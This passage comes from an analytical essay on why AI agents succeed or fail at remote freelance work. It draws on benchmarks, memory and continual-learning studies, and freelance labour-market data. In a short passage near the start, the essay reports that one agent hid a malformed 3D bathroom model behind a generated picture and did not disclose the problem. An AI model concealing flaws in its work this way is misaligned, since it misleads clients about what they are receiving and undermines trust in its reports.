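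Some work that seems to show poor taste may also reflect the agents' tools. Clients would have rejected several agents' videos for their robotic voice-overs, but the agents' standard speech tool was OpenAI's tts-1. Even an agent that noticed how robotic the voice sounded might have had no good way to improve it.

GPT-5.5's bathroom project is more complicated because the agent failed in two ways. Through a lack of skill or visual perception, it built a malformed 3D model, even though it had Blender, a professional 3D program, on its desktop. It then covered this up with a generated picture, which was a failure of judgment or honesty, since a good freelancer would have told the client about the problem. But even if the agent had done so, the client would still have rejected the project because the agent couldn't build the bathroom.

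This suggests that repairing rejected work would be a better way to analyze failures than sorting comments. Evaluators could have a professional fix only one thing, for example by carrying out the agent's own plan in Blender, and then judge the work again. The share of projects that became acceptable would show how much that improvement helped. If most projects need two repairs to become acceptable, no single capability is holding agents back on them.

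### What the successes have in common

The few projects that agents completed in 2025 included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music, which is a small part of a podcast editor's job. Manus made two Halloween advertisements for a food company, with the right discount code. Agents also did well at logos, reports and interactive charts.

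Dunham reports that evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's logos and other images to the professional's. This counts against the view that agents mainly lack taste, because a logo has few requirements that anyone can check and its value depends almost entirely on how it looks. Sehwag says the preference is partly because such work is subjective, so a polished image can win people over. But no client, Sehwag says, would pay for an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions. Getting the dimensions right takes precise control of the drawing and little taste.

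Agents seem to have done well when a tool could do the hard part in one step, and badly when they had to guide a tool through many steps and look or listen after each one. This may describe the results better than Scale AI's distinction, which is that agents do better at making something new than at editing existing work or following an exact brief. Agents could remove the accompaniment from a song, which is a kind of editing.

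Games are an example of the second kind of work. One brief is for a browser game in which objects fall into a box, bounce slightly and merge when two of the same kind touch, with a "satisfying" sound when they land. An agent can read its code to confirm that the game plays a sound, but it has to play the game to find out whether the bounce looks right or the sound is annoying. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents failed to check and fix their work especially often in projects like this, where checking means watching, listening and interacting.

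Telling an agent to look at its work wasn't enough. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to take screenshots of its files and inspect them for quality. It completed five projects, the same number as Grok 4, which worked through typed commands and had no such instructions. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test.

Models still seem to be much better at code than at seeing and hearing. On one of Scale Labs' coding tests, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. The best score is 55.4% on a test of intuitive reasoning about images and video, and 60.4% on a test of spoken conversation. The tests aren't equally difficult, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits this explanation.

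The latest jump in the index also fits. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new model's improvements. It also lists coding and reasoning, so the share of the gain that came from better vision is unknown.

Poor senses and weak software skills therefore explain many of the failures in the index, probably more than poor taste does. But they matter so much partly because of the projects that Mazeika and colleagues chose. In a sample with more writing and back-end programming, they would explain fewer of the failures.

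### Why longer projects aren't harder

To check whether agents fail longer projects more often, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how many hours the professional had spent. The success rate of each model it tested stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. If small errors built up over a job, those rates should have fallen.

This is very different from what Ord's original half-life model predicts. Suppose an agent completes 15.8% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours. Its half-life $h$ then satisfies

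$$2^{-11.5/h} = 0.158,$$

which gives an $h$ of about 4.3 hours. Such an agent would complete 73% of two-hour projects but only about 0.2% of 40-hour ones. Real agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones. The 2025 results are consistent with this, though there are too few to prove much. The six projects that Manus completed were worth an average of $287, which is more than the median project.

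The Center's explanation is that the hours a job takes a professional are a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Agents still fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but can produce in minutes digital art or code that would take a person hours. So the simplest version of the reliability diagnosis, that agents fail at long jobs because of their length, doesn't explain the failures in this kind of freelancing.

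Errors could still build up over the agent's own steps. An illustration that takes a professional 20 hours might take an agent one command, while a two-hour repair to a 3D model might take it 300 mouse clicks. To test whether errors build up this way, the Center would have to compare success with the number of steps each project requires of an agent. It couldn't use the number of steps agents took, because an agent that gives up early takes few.

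The mix of projects could also hide an effect of length. In an invented example, agents complete 30% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, and 10% of short animation projects and 5% of long ones. If coding makes up a quarter of the short projects and three-quarters of the long ones, and animation makes up the rest, agents will complete 15% of all short projects and about 16% of all long ones. The overall success rate barely changes, even though length makes both kinds of work harder. Fable 5 completed 38 projects in 23 categories, an average of fewer than two per category, which is too few to show whether this happened. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a better test.

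When Dunham asked about the low scores, Sehwag answered, "The keyword is reliability." Sehwag meant that agents can do parts of a project but rarely get the whole thing right, regardless of how long the project takes. The client with the bathroom also wanted three designs for it, with at least three pictures of each, six furniture layouts for the apartment, and separate plans for the lighting, the electrical outlets, the floors and the toilet. If an agent has an 84% chance of meeting each of a project's ten essential requirements, it will meet all ten only about 17% of the time.

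A short project can have as many requirements as a long one, so this account can explain both why scores are low and why they don't depend on project length. It is less useful for deciding what to improve. An agent might fail to deliver a required lighting plan because it overlooked a line in the brief, or because it can't draw lighting plans.

### How agents do at office work

The same models do much better on tests built around documents. When the best agent scored 2.5% on the RLI in 2025, models were already near human parity on OpenAI's GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues found that GDPval consists mostly of software, research and writing, while most RLI projects involve other kinds of work. RLI projects also take people more than twice as long on average, but success on the RLI doesn't fall with length, so the type of work better explains the gap.

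Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark tests agents on legal, banking and consulting tasks that involve real office software and would take a professional several hours. According to *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents, compared with 21.3% on the RLI. Fable 5.1 scores 68.6%, compared with 17.9%.

The tests define success differently, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, a model has the same long-term memory and ability to learn on both tests, so weaknesses in those can't easily explain why it does more than three times as well on one as on the other. Poor judgment can't easily explain the gap either, because legal and consulting work also requires judgment. The most obvious difference is that an agent needs vision to examine a ring, whereas it can read a contract as text.

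AI models can't yet do all office work either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading criteria. Even Fable 5.2, which Hong tested later, did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

Planning a research project mostly involves reading, thinking and writing, so weak visual perception can't explain a failure there. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather their own context, whereas RLI agents receive complete briefs. Poor judgment and missing context are therefore more plausible causes of failure on Epoch's tasks than on the RLI. The result also shows that an agent can earn about two-thirds of the available marks without doing the work well enough to be hired for it, so partial scores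 can be misleading.

### What one-off projects can't reveal

Mazeika and colleagues looked for categories made up mainly of self-contained projects and avoided those made up of open-ended, long-term contracts. They also instructed the agents not to ask questions. The absence of memory, learning and communication from the list of faults is therefore not evidence that agents are good at them.

The professionals brought skills from earlier work, having completed an average of 89 jobs and 2,341 hours on Upwork. But the rise from 6 successful projects to 99 suggests that developers are quickly training comparable skills into agents before the agents work for any client.

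That rise is the strongest evidence in the index against the view that a lack of continual learning is the main limit on one-off commissions. The agents improved because companies released better models and the Center gave them better tools, not because the agents carried lessons from one client's projects to the next. At least two-fifths of these projects evidently require no learning from earlier clients, and that figure will rise if the next models do better.

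## Whether notes and long context can replace learning

In a permanent job, unlike a one-off commission, the employer expects the hundredth piece of work to be better than the first. People who think a lack of learning holds agents back and people who don't make different predictions about that hundredth piece. Suppose a podcast host asks for 20 corrections to a new editor's first episode, and half of them concern things the editor can write down, such as the sponsor's wording. Suppose also that a human editor needs a fifth fewer corrections each time their experience doubles. The number for episode $n$ is then

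$$20 \times 0.8^{\log_2 n},$$

which is about 10 for the tenth episode and 4.5 for the hundredth. If Patel is right, an agent that keeps notes will soon get down to 10 corrections and stay there, because the other 10 need skill that its notes can't give it. If his critics are right, better notes and longer context will take the agent down the human curve or below it.

Ten episodes wouldn't be enough for the host to tell who was right, because the person and the agent would need about the same number of corrections. Most experiments on the question stop after five or ten tasks.

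### What each substitute stores, loses and costs

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep the record of every past job in the context window. This preserves all the details, and the model can imitate examples that nobody has turned into a rule. But two jobs of 500,000 tokens each would fill a million-token window. Rereading also takes a lot of computation, since an agent that rereads every earlier job before each new one will have reread 4,950 job records by the end of its hundredth job. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position paper from a company that sells AI infrastructure, points out that the working memory for a long context can become larger than the model's weights. Llama 3 70B would reach that point at about 440,000 tokens.

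An agent can instead write a summary for the next session at the end of each job. Summaries are quick to read, but the agent has to predict what will matter later. Claude Code, for example, left out the reason for Patel's optimization, and that reason turned out to matter.

Retrieval keeps the full record on disk. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest. The store can be enormous and searching it takes little computation, but the search can miss a relevant passage that doesn't resemble the request. For example, if the host asks for a faster opening, the software may not find the note about a guest who hates being cut off.

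Agents can also write and edit their own instructions. An agent that has worked out how to export captions can save the steps as a skill file and follow them in later sessions. This works well for procedures, but the file usually leaves out the attempts that led to each rule, so the agent can't easily tell later whether the rule was right.

Fine-tuning on a firm's records changes the model's weights or, with a method such as LoRA, adds a small adapter to them. The model may pick up a house style that no document describes, and it has less to reread. But nobody can correct one old price directly in the weights, and the firm has to train again when it moves to a new model.

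Finally, an AI company can retrain its model on experience from many customers. Cursor has updated its coding model this way as often as every five hours. Developers more commonly retrain on everything the model already learned plus the new material, which Transformer compares to relearning how to drive to learn parallel parking. Pooled training does little to teach a model a preference that only one customer has, and a customer may not want its records to improve a model that its competitors use.

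### How much agents improve with practice

Some of the best evidence that agents can learn with fixed weights comes from games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Agents can't have learned such rules in training. The agents played each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest, and repeated the whole series three times from scratch. In half the games, details such as the characters or the layout changed from one play to the next, but the rules stayed the same.

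The researchers scored each play as a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible. They then subtracted the average of the first two or three plays from the average of the last two or three. These are the gains, in percentage points, for six ways of carrying experience forward:

| What the agent keeps between plays | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
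| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Full record of earlier plays | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Written reflections on each play | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Instructions that evolve after each play | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Workflows from successful plays only | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Agents that kept nothing didn't improve, so the gains in the other rows came mostly from experience. Keeping full records worked best with Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 it worked no better than written reflections. Saving only what worked did poorly with all three models.

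General-purpose coding scaffolds beat all of these methods. Opus 5 gained 27.1 points in Claude Code, which lets the model decide when to reread old feedback or run a calculation. It averaged 62.3 over all plays.

The researchers also had 21 to 30 college students play each game without AI tools or code. On average, the students gained 10.4 points and scored 31.2, so Opus 5 learned these games much better than the average student. The best student in each game peaked at 84.3 on average, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the student figure uses the best of more than 20 people, chosen separately for each game after the results were in, while the Opus 5 figure is an average over three runs of one agent.

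The top students varied their approach more than agents did. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next play 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 5 using the methods in the table. The students had only 39 such drops, so the difference could be due to chance.

This seriously weakens the view that learning requires changing the weights. It does less damage to Patel's claim about jobs, because a game gives an exact score within minutes and a podcast doesn't. People did better than language models in a setting more like an office, where players had to adapt to partners they couldn't see, using only feedback on how the group had done. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of people reliably improved over repeated games, while groups of language models stayed flat or got worse over ten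 games. The paper dates from April, so its models are older than Opus 5.

In *Continual Learning Exam*, which uses professional work, agents keep their notes from one series of assignments to the next. With feedback, Opus 5 in Claude Code passed the first assignment in 86% of series. Among series in which it had passed the previous assignment, it passed the second in 66%, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. These rates show no clear improvement, but later assignments have longer checklists, so learning may have roughly balanced the extra difficulty. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what the notes contributed would require a second run, with the agent's memory reset before each series.

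The scaffold made a large difference in that test. Six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a scaffold called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. The scaffolds may differ in more than memory, but the gap suggests that some of an agent's failures to learn may come from its scaffold rather than its model's weights.

### How notes go wrong

A bad note can be worse than no note. In one of the games by Li and colleagues, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. An agent running Opus 5 tried combining jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth play prohibited every combination of higher-level gems, including combinations it had never tried. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. An agent that reads the prohibition as established fact has little reason to test it, though a person might also give up too early.

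Facts also go out of date. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In an early session, a user gives the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells it not to act yet. In a later session, the agent needs that fact but isn't told it again. Agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks, while agents with memory succeeded 55% to 100% of the time when they needed a single fact that hadn't changed.

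In the hardest version, the user changed the fact before the agent needed it. Success then depended heavily on the type of memory:

| Type of memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieval of similar passages | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 95% | 75% | 100% |

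Retrieval did badly because it could return the old and new values together without indicating which was current. Even when it returned the latest value, the agent used that value in only 30 of 55 cases. The list of facts worked better alone than with retrieval added, because retrieval brought the old values back.

These agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and old model, but Mishra and Mishra found the same pattern in a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5. Rereading every past session also worked well for changed facts. In the simplest customer support tasks, it cost about 0.13 cents per session, compared with 0.07 cents for the list of facts and 0.05 cents for no memory. At these prices, an employer should care much more about mistakes than about cost, at least until the record of past sessions gets long.

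Some agents also bring up notes that have nothing to do with the task. The essay *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5 does this persistently and treats any note at the start of its context as important. Claude ignored an irrelevant note that Kimi K2.5 brought up.

Recalling a fact is easier than using it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on a test of recalling long conversations scored 40% to 60% on *MemoryArena* (2026). In MemoryArena, agents navigate websites or plan around someone's preferences, and later tasks depend on what they learned in earlier ones. These tasks would be harder than recall even if they didn't require memory, so poor use of memory may explain only part of the drop.

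No single memory system seems to work for everything. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with giving the model a long context, which remained highly competitive. Retrieval was strong for tasks that depend on knowledge. Saved procedures worked better for carrying out tasks, provided the new task had the same structure as the old ones.

It is less clear whether notes get worse as they grow. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), agents carried out chains of linked tasks in an e-mail program, with all their earlier work still in context. One fine-tuned model completed 60% of single tasks, 20% of five-task chains and 6.7% of ten-task chains. The paper attributes the decline partly to the growing record. But if each task had an independent 60% chance of success, the model would have completed only 8% of five-task chains and 0.6% of ten-task chains. So these results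 don't show that a longer record made each task harder.

### The case for "prosaic" continual learning

Some people expect ordinary engineering to fix most of these faults. *When Memories Get Good* calls this "prosaic" continual learning. After each job, the model writes a few short memories that are always in its context, such as the client's preferred language, and detailed documentation that it can look up. According to the essay, this works only moderately well today because good notes are hard to write. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how that copy will respond to the note.

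Developers could train this skill directly. The model would do a job and write notes, and new copies would then use the notes on $m$ further jobs, most of them similar and some unrelated. If the copies score $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the first scores $r_0$, and the notes are $\ell$ tokens long, the reward could be

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_m - \lambda \ell,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty for length. The unrelated jobs would teach the model when to ignore a note. The essay presents this as an untested sketch, but it uses the same kind of reinforcement learning that companies already use.

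The essay also estimates how long an agent's memories would fit in its context window. If a job needs 500,000 tokens of a million-token window, the other 500,000 are free for memories. An agent that does ten jobs a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each will fill that space in 50 days. If it saves 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space will last 500 days. When a better model comes out, it can inherit the notes, correct them and compress them.

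The figures are invented, but they give good reason to think that space needn't be the main problem. We can learn little from them about the quality of notes, since the rule that ruined the gem game needed only a line or two. The tests with changing details are more encouraging. When the details changed from play to play, Claude Sonnet 5's average improvement per play fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while the more capable Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Opus 5 could apply a rule it learned about one boss to a new boss, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again. If this ability keeps improving with each model, the same notes will become more useful.

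The essay concedes that notes supply information and that the model becomes more capable only when the next generation arrives. For some employers, a better model would be enough. In the podcast example, a new model might need five fewer corrections for craft without having learned anything from this host. The large rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly such improvements can come. But a general improvement won't remove corrections that depend on this host's taste.

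*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the prosaic approach with building airplanes, which didn't require engineers to work out how to flap wings. The comparison is fair if employers care only about results, but it doesn't settle whether notes produce the same results as learning, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### The case for putting skill into the weights

An experienced editor may know that an answer should end half a second earlier without being able to explain why. Such skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words, so written notes can't fully convey it to an agent.

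A defender of notes can reply that an agent doesn't need the rule if it has enough examples. The agent could keep 30 rough drafts in its context, along with the versions the client approved. That is plausible for newsletters, where 30 pairs of drafts might take up 100,000 tokens, but much less plausible for video, where the footage for one episode would fill the context window. So notes and context are a better substitute for learning in work with text than in work with sound and pictures.

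The start-up Engram uses adapters to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, told Sequoia Capital that such a model can use 100 times fewer tokens because it doesn't have to reread the team's files. In one example, it answers a question in 100 tokens, while the best general models would use 100,000. They named Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, a legal AI company, as partners. Engram's business depends on these claims, and saving tokens would matter little if the answers were worse. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so Engram can't use it on a closed model unless the owner cooperates.

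Biderman doesn't expect weights to replace notes. He thinks an agent should keep using files and tools, and that the hard part is deciding what to train into the weights. He says facts that change often are difficult to train in.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* supports that division of labor. It compared eight methods of adapting Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first to tool use, then to finance questions and then to biology questions. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the instructions were rewritten for biology. Rewriting instructions can therefore cause something like catastrophic forgetting even though the weights never change. Self-distillation, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behavior,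 finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

The results were different for changing facts. The researchers updated the model from four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and tested it on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, though it reached only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Of the methods that change the weights, reinforcement learning updated facts best, but it did badly in another test where the feedback was noisy, as most feedback at work is.

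A larger model might forget less or write better instructions, so these numbers are a poor guide to what Opus 5 could do. But they suggest that an agent needs to keep lasting skills in its weights and current facts in its notes.

### Jobs the substitutes already serve

Notes already work in jobs where new employees mostly have to learn facts and procedures. Customer support is a good example, because agents given a list of current facts scored 95% even when a customer's details had changed. Notes also suit scheduling and similar office assistance, as well as IT work if someone keeps the records accurate. An employer would still want a person to approve large refunds, since the tests involved short, simple tasks and mistakes in the remaining 5% could be expensive.

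Notes suit software maintenance for a different reason. The code, its history and its documentation are already text that an agent can search, and automatic tests can expose some wrong lessons before they do much harm. Pooled retraining covers general programming and bookkeeping skills, which thousands of employers need, so each employer's notes need to cover only its own conventions.

Notes and long context work less well for podcast editing and brand design. Feedback in these jobs is sparse and hard to interpret, many useful examples are too large for the context window, and a general model can't learn one client's taste from other clients. An account manager's job falls in between. An agent can use notes to track promises to a client, but it may not learn from a year of calls that this client goes quiet before canceling a contract.

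## Which improvement would let AI replace the most remote work

An AI agent could in principle do many jobs remotely, such as making a single product video, editing a podcast episode every week, or working as a firm's account manager. The same improvement would help it much more in some of these jobs than in others. To rank the possible improvements, suppose developers could raise one capability to the level of a good employee while the others stayed the same.

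### The gain from each fix

Perfect memory would help AI agents complete few additional one-off projects, because they have no history with the client to remember. Continual learning would probably add few as well. Better communication would help where the request has gaps, and better reliability or taste would each let agents complete some projects they now fail. But in video, design and 3D modeling, the largest gain would probably come from seeing and hearing the work properly and operating professional software, which are outside these five capabilities.

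In repeated work for one client, the agent first has to do a job that the client will accept. Knowing a host's every preference doesn't help if the agent can't tell when the picture and sound are out of sync. Once its first job is good enough, the most useful improvement depends on what would make the hundredth better. In customer support, the agent mostly needs facts, which notes can already supply, so the remaining problem is the occasional expensive mistake. In editing and brand design, it mostly needs better craft, so the ability to learn would help most.

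People in open-ended jobs have to decide for themselves what to work on. An account manager decides which client to call, and a researcher decides which idea to drop. Better judgment would probably let AI take over more of this work than any other improvement. Better learning is a close second, because good decisions depend on knowing the particular company and its clients.

| Type of work | Likely constraint | Basis |
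|---|---|---|
| One-off, mostly visual or audio | Perception and software skills | Inference from failed freelance projects |
| One-off text or code, clear brief | Judgment about quality | Inference from tests of whether code meets maintainers' standards |
| One-off text or code, vague brief | Communication | Experiments, but with gaps that researchers created |
| Repeated, mostly facts and procedures | Reliability, since notes supply most of the memory | Inference from short simulated tasks |
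| Repeated, mostly craft | Continual learning, once the first job is acceptable | Inference |
| Open-ended post | Judgment, then continual learning | Inference, with some support from AI companies |

These rows cover very different amounts of work. If one-off projects were 5% of all remote work, letting AI do all of them would replace less work than letting it do a tenth of everything else. Most remote workers have continuing jobs, so continual learning is the best candidate for the largest total gain. An agent with good judgment but no ability to learn would start each day as unfamiliar with its employer as a new hire, whereas a good learner would also pick up much of the judgment that employer wants.

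Learning ranks first partly because raising it to a person's level would be such a large step. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use $10^{27}$, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth, to train one model. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people for the same amount of computing, Greenblatt argued, companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman. Patel added that copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs. The comparison is therefore uneven. If each capability improved by a smaller step, such as one year's progress, better vision and software skills might let AI take over more work than better learning would.

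### What AI companies have handed over

AI companies have fewer reasons than most employers to keep people in jobs that AI can do. They know their own models well, pay less to run them than customers do, and employ people who can get the most out of them. The work their staff still do is therefore a good guide to what the models can't do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and messages, grouped them into categories, and had Claude rate each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of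 a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude may have overrated its own role, although a constant bias couldn't explain such a large rise. The figures suggest that an employer can hand over work very quickly once a model can do it. They also suggest that about three-quarters of the research still needed a person to do more than supervise, even at a company with a strong incentive to automate it.

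METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

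Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through more computing power, at a rate $g_c$, and through better algorithms, at a rate $g_a$. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, by a factor $x$, then doubling overall progress requires

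$$g_c + x g_a = 2(g_c + g_a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_a}.$$

Cotra estimates that $x$ is 2.5 to 3, assuming computing power contributes between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their labor, their labor has to speed up by a factor of $x^2$. Cotra widens the range for $x$ to between 2 and 3, which gives a factor of 4 to 9, and then settles on roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find. This estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

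On these figures, making researchers ten times faster only doubled the company's progress, because the supply of computing power didn't speed up with them. Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which helps them enormously but doesn't replace them.

Much of the work people still do is checking and choosing. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A June 2026 Anthropic essay, summarized by gentic.news, named research taste and judgment as people's remaining advantage, meaning the ability to see which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. That advantage may not last. Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step in research sessions than the person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing what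 to study for a year, but this evidence supports the guess that judgment limits open-ended work.

### What clients have stopped buying

Freelance markets provide evidence about ordinary clients, who can use AI themselves or pay a person. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared categories that language models can largely do, such as translation, with categories where models are little use, such as audio and music production. If $\Delta_E$ is the average change in log contracts after ChatGPT's release for freelancers in the most exposed category, and $\Delta_U$ is the change in an unexposed one, the estimated effect is

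$$\theta = \Delta_E - \Delta_U = -0.0725,$$

or a relative fall of 7.0%. In the last four quarters it was 9.6%.

That is a small fall for work that models have done well for years. The true effect may be larger, because the data leave out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, and people who lost work to AI had more reason to leave. A contract also counts as human work even if the freelancer used AI for most of it.

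Siddiq and Zhang found signs that this was happening. In exposed categories, a freelancer's experience, education and ratings became less useful for predicting who would get work, while price became more useful. The fall in contracts would by itself produce part of the first change, but not the second. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, especially in the last year. If AI makes freelancers' work more alike, clients have less reason to pay for experience. This fits the guess that accumulated learning matters less in one-off projects than in permanent jobs.

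Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared the work people do in ChatGPT with the work clients post on Upwork. For each of 63 categories, they divided the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If people were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with a ratio above one should have lost share on Upwork and the others should have gained it. That happened in 43 categories. Chance alone would produce about 32, so the pattern is probably real, though it has many exceptions.

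The clearest contrast is between content writing and video. Writing makes up 14.5% of ChatGPT conversations, and Upwork job posts for it fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Video and animation make up only 1% of conversations, and posts for them grew by about a third relative to the rest of the market. This matches what agents can do, since Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI already did so much of it.

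The evidence for programming is less clear. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, web development's share of Upwork's posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, more than any other category's, while software testing's share rose by 0.58. We would expect this if AI wrote more of the code and people checked it, but mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points, which doesn't fit that explanation.

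Small jobs seem to be disappearing first. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Chin and colleagues found that projects involving AI had budgets about 52% larger than similar projects without it. Hourly contracts involving AI used about 41% more hours, at almost the same hourly rate. Clients may be attempting more because AI makes parts of the work cheap, or large projects may be more likely to involve AI. Either way, clients who use AI are still buying a lot of human work.

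### Whether slow adoption is the real limit

Perhaps agents are already good enough for much more work, and employers are slow to use them because of habit, cost, distrust or fear of liability. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that AI may do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need to hold a person accountable, and lower prices may increase demand. In an Upwork announcement, the economist Nick Bloom describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

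Patel dismissed this explanation in December 2025 as "cope for missing capabilities". He borrowed a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join a new economy immediately. An AI with the same abilities could do so too. Patel thinks it would be even easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers often can't tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company that had tested one copy of an AI could run another without risking a bad hire.

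This is a strong argument about a complete AI worker, but it doesn't show that missing capabilities explain all of today's gap. An immigrant can sign a contract, hold a professional license and answer in court for negligence, and an agent can't. Legal requirements can delay immigrants too, since even an excellent foreign surgeon may need years to qualify for a local license.

Patel also compared the earnings of knowledge workers, tens of trillions of dollars a year, with AI companies' revenue, which he estimated at about one ten-thousandth of that. He took the gap as evidence that the models were nowhere near as capable as people. But competition can hold the price of AI far below the value of its work. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in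 early 2026. At 8-fold a year, revenue would grow ten-thousandfold in about four and a half years. That pace probably won't last that long, but revenue wouldn't be growing this fast if customers were reluctant to adopt AI. The revenue includes payments for AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them.

Cost and trust also depend partly on capability. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each Remote Labor Index project and succeeded on 15.8%. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional, and someone would still have had to check which results were acceptable. Doubling its success rate would halve that cost. Likewise, an employer may be right not to trust an agent with refunds, because the agent sometimes gets them wrong.

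The contrast between writing and video is harder to explain by slow adoption, because clients for both use the same site and could use the same AI products, yet demand moved in opposite directions. Legal work is the best evidence for slow adoption. Agents do well on tests of legal work, but corporate and contract law's share of Upwork's posts rose by 0.49 percentage points in a year. Clients may well want a lawyer who is responsible for the advice. Slow adoption probably matters most in licensed professions and large organizations, while missing capabilities explain more of the pattern in ordinary freelance work.

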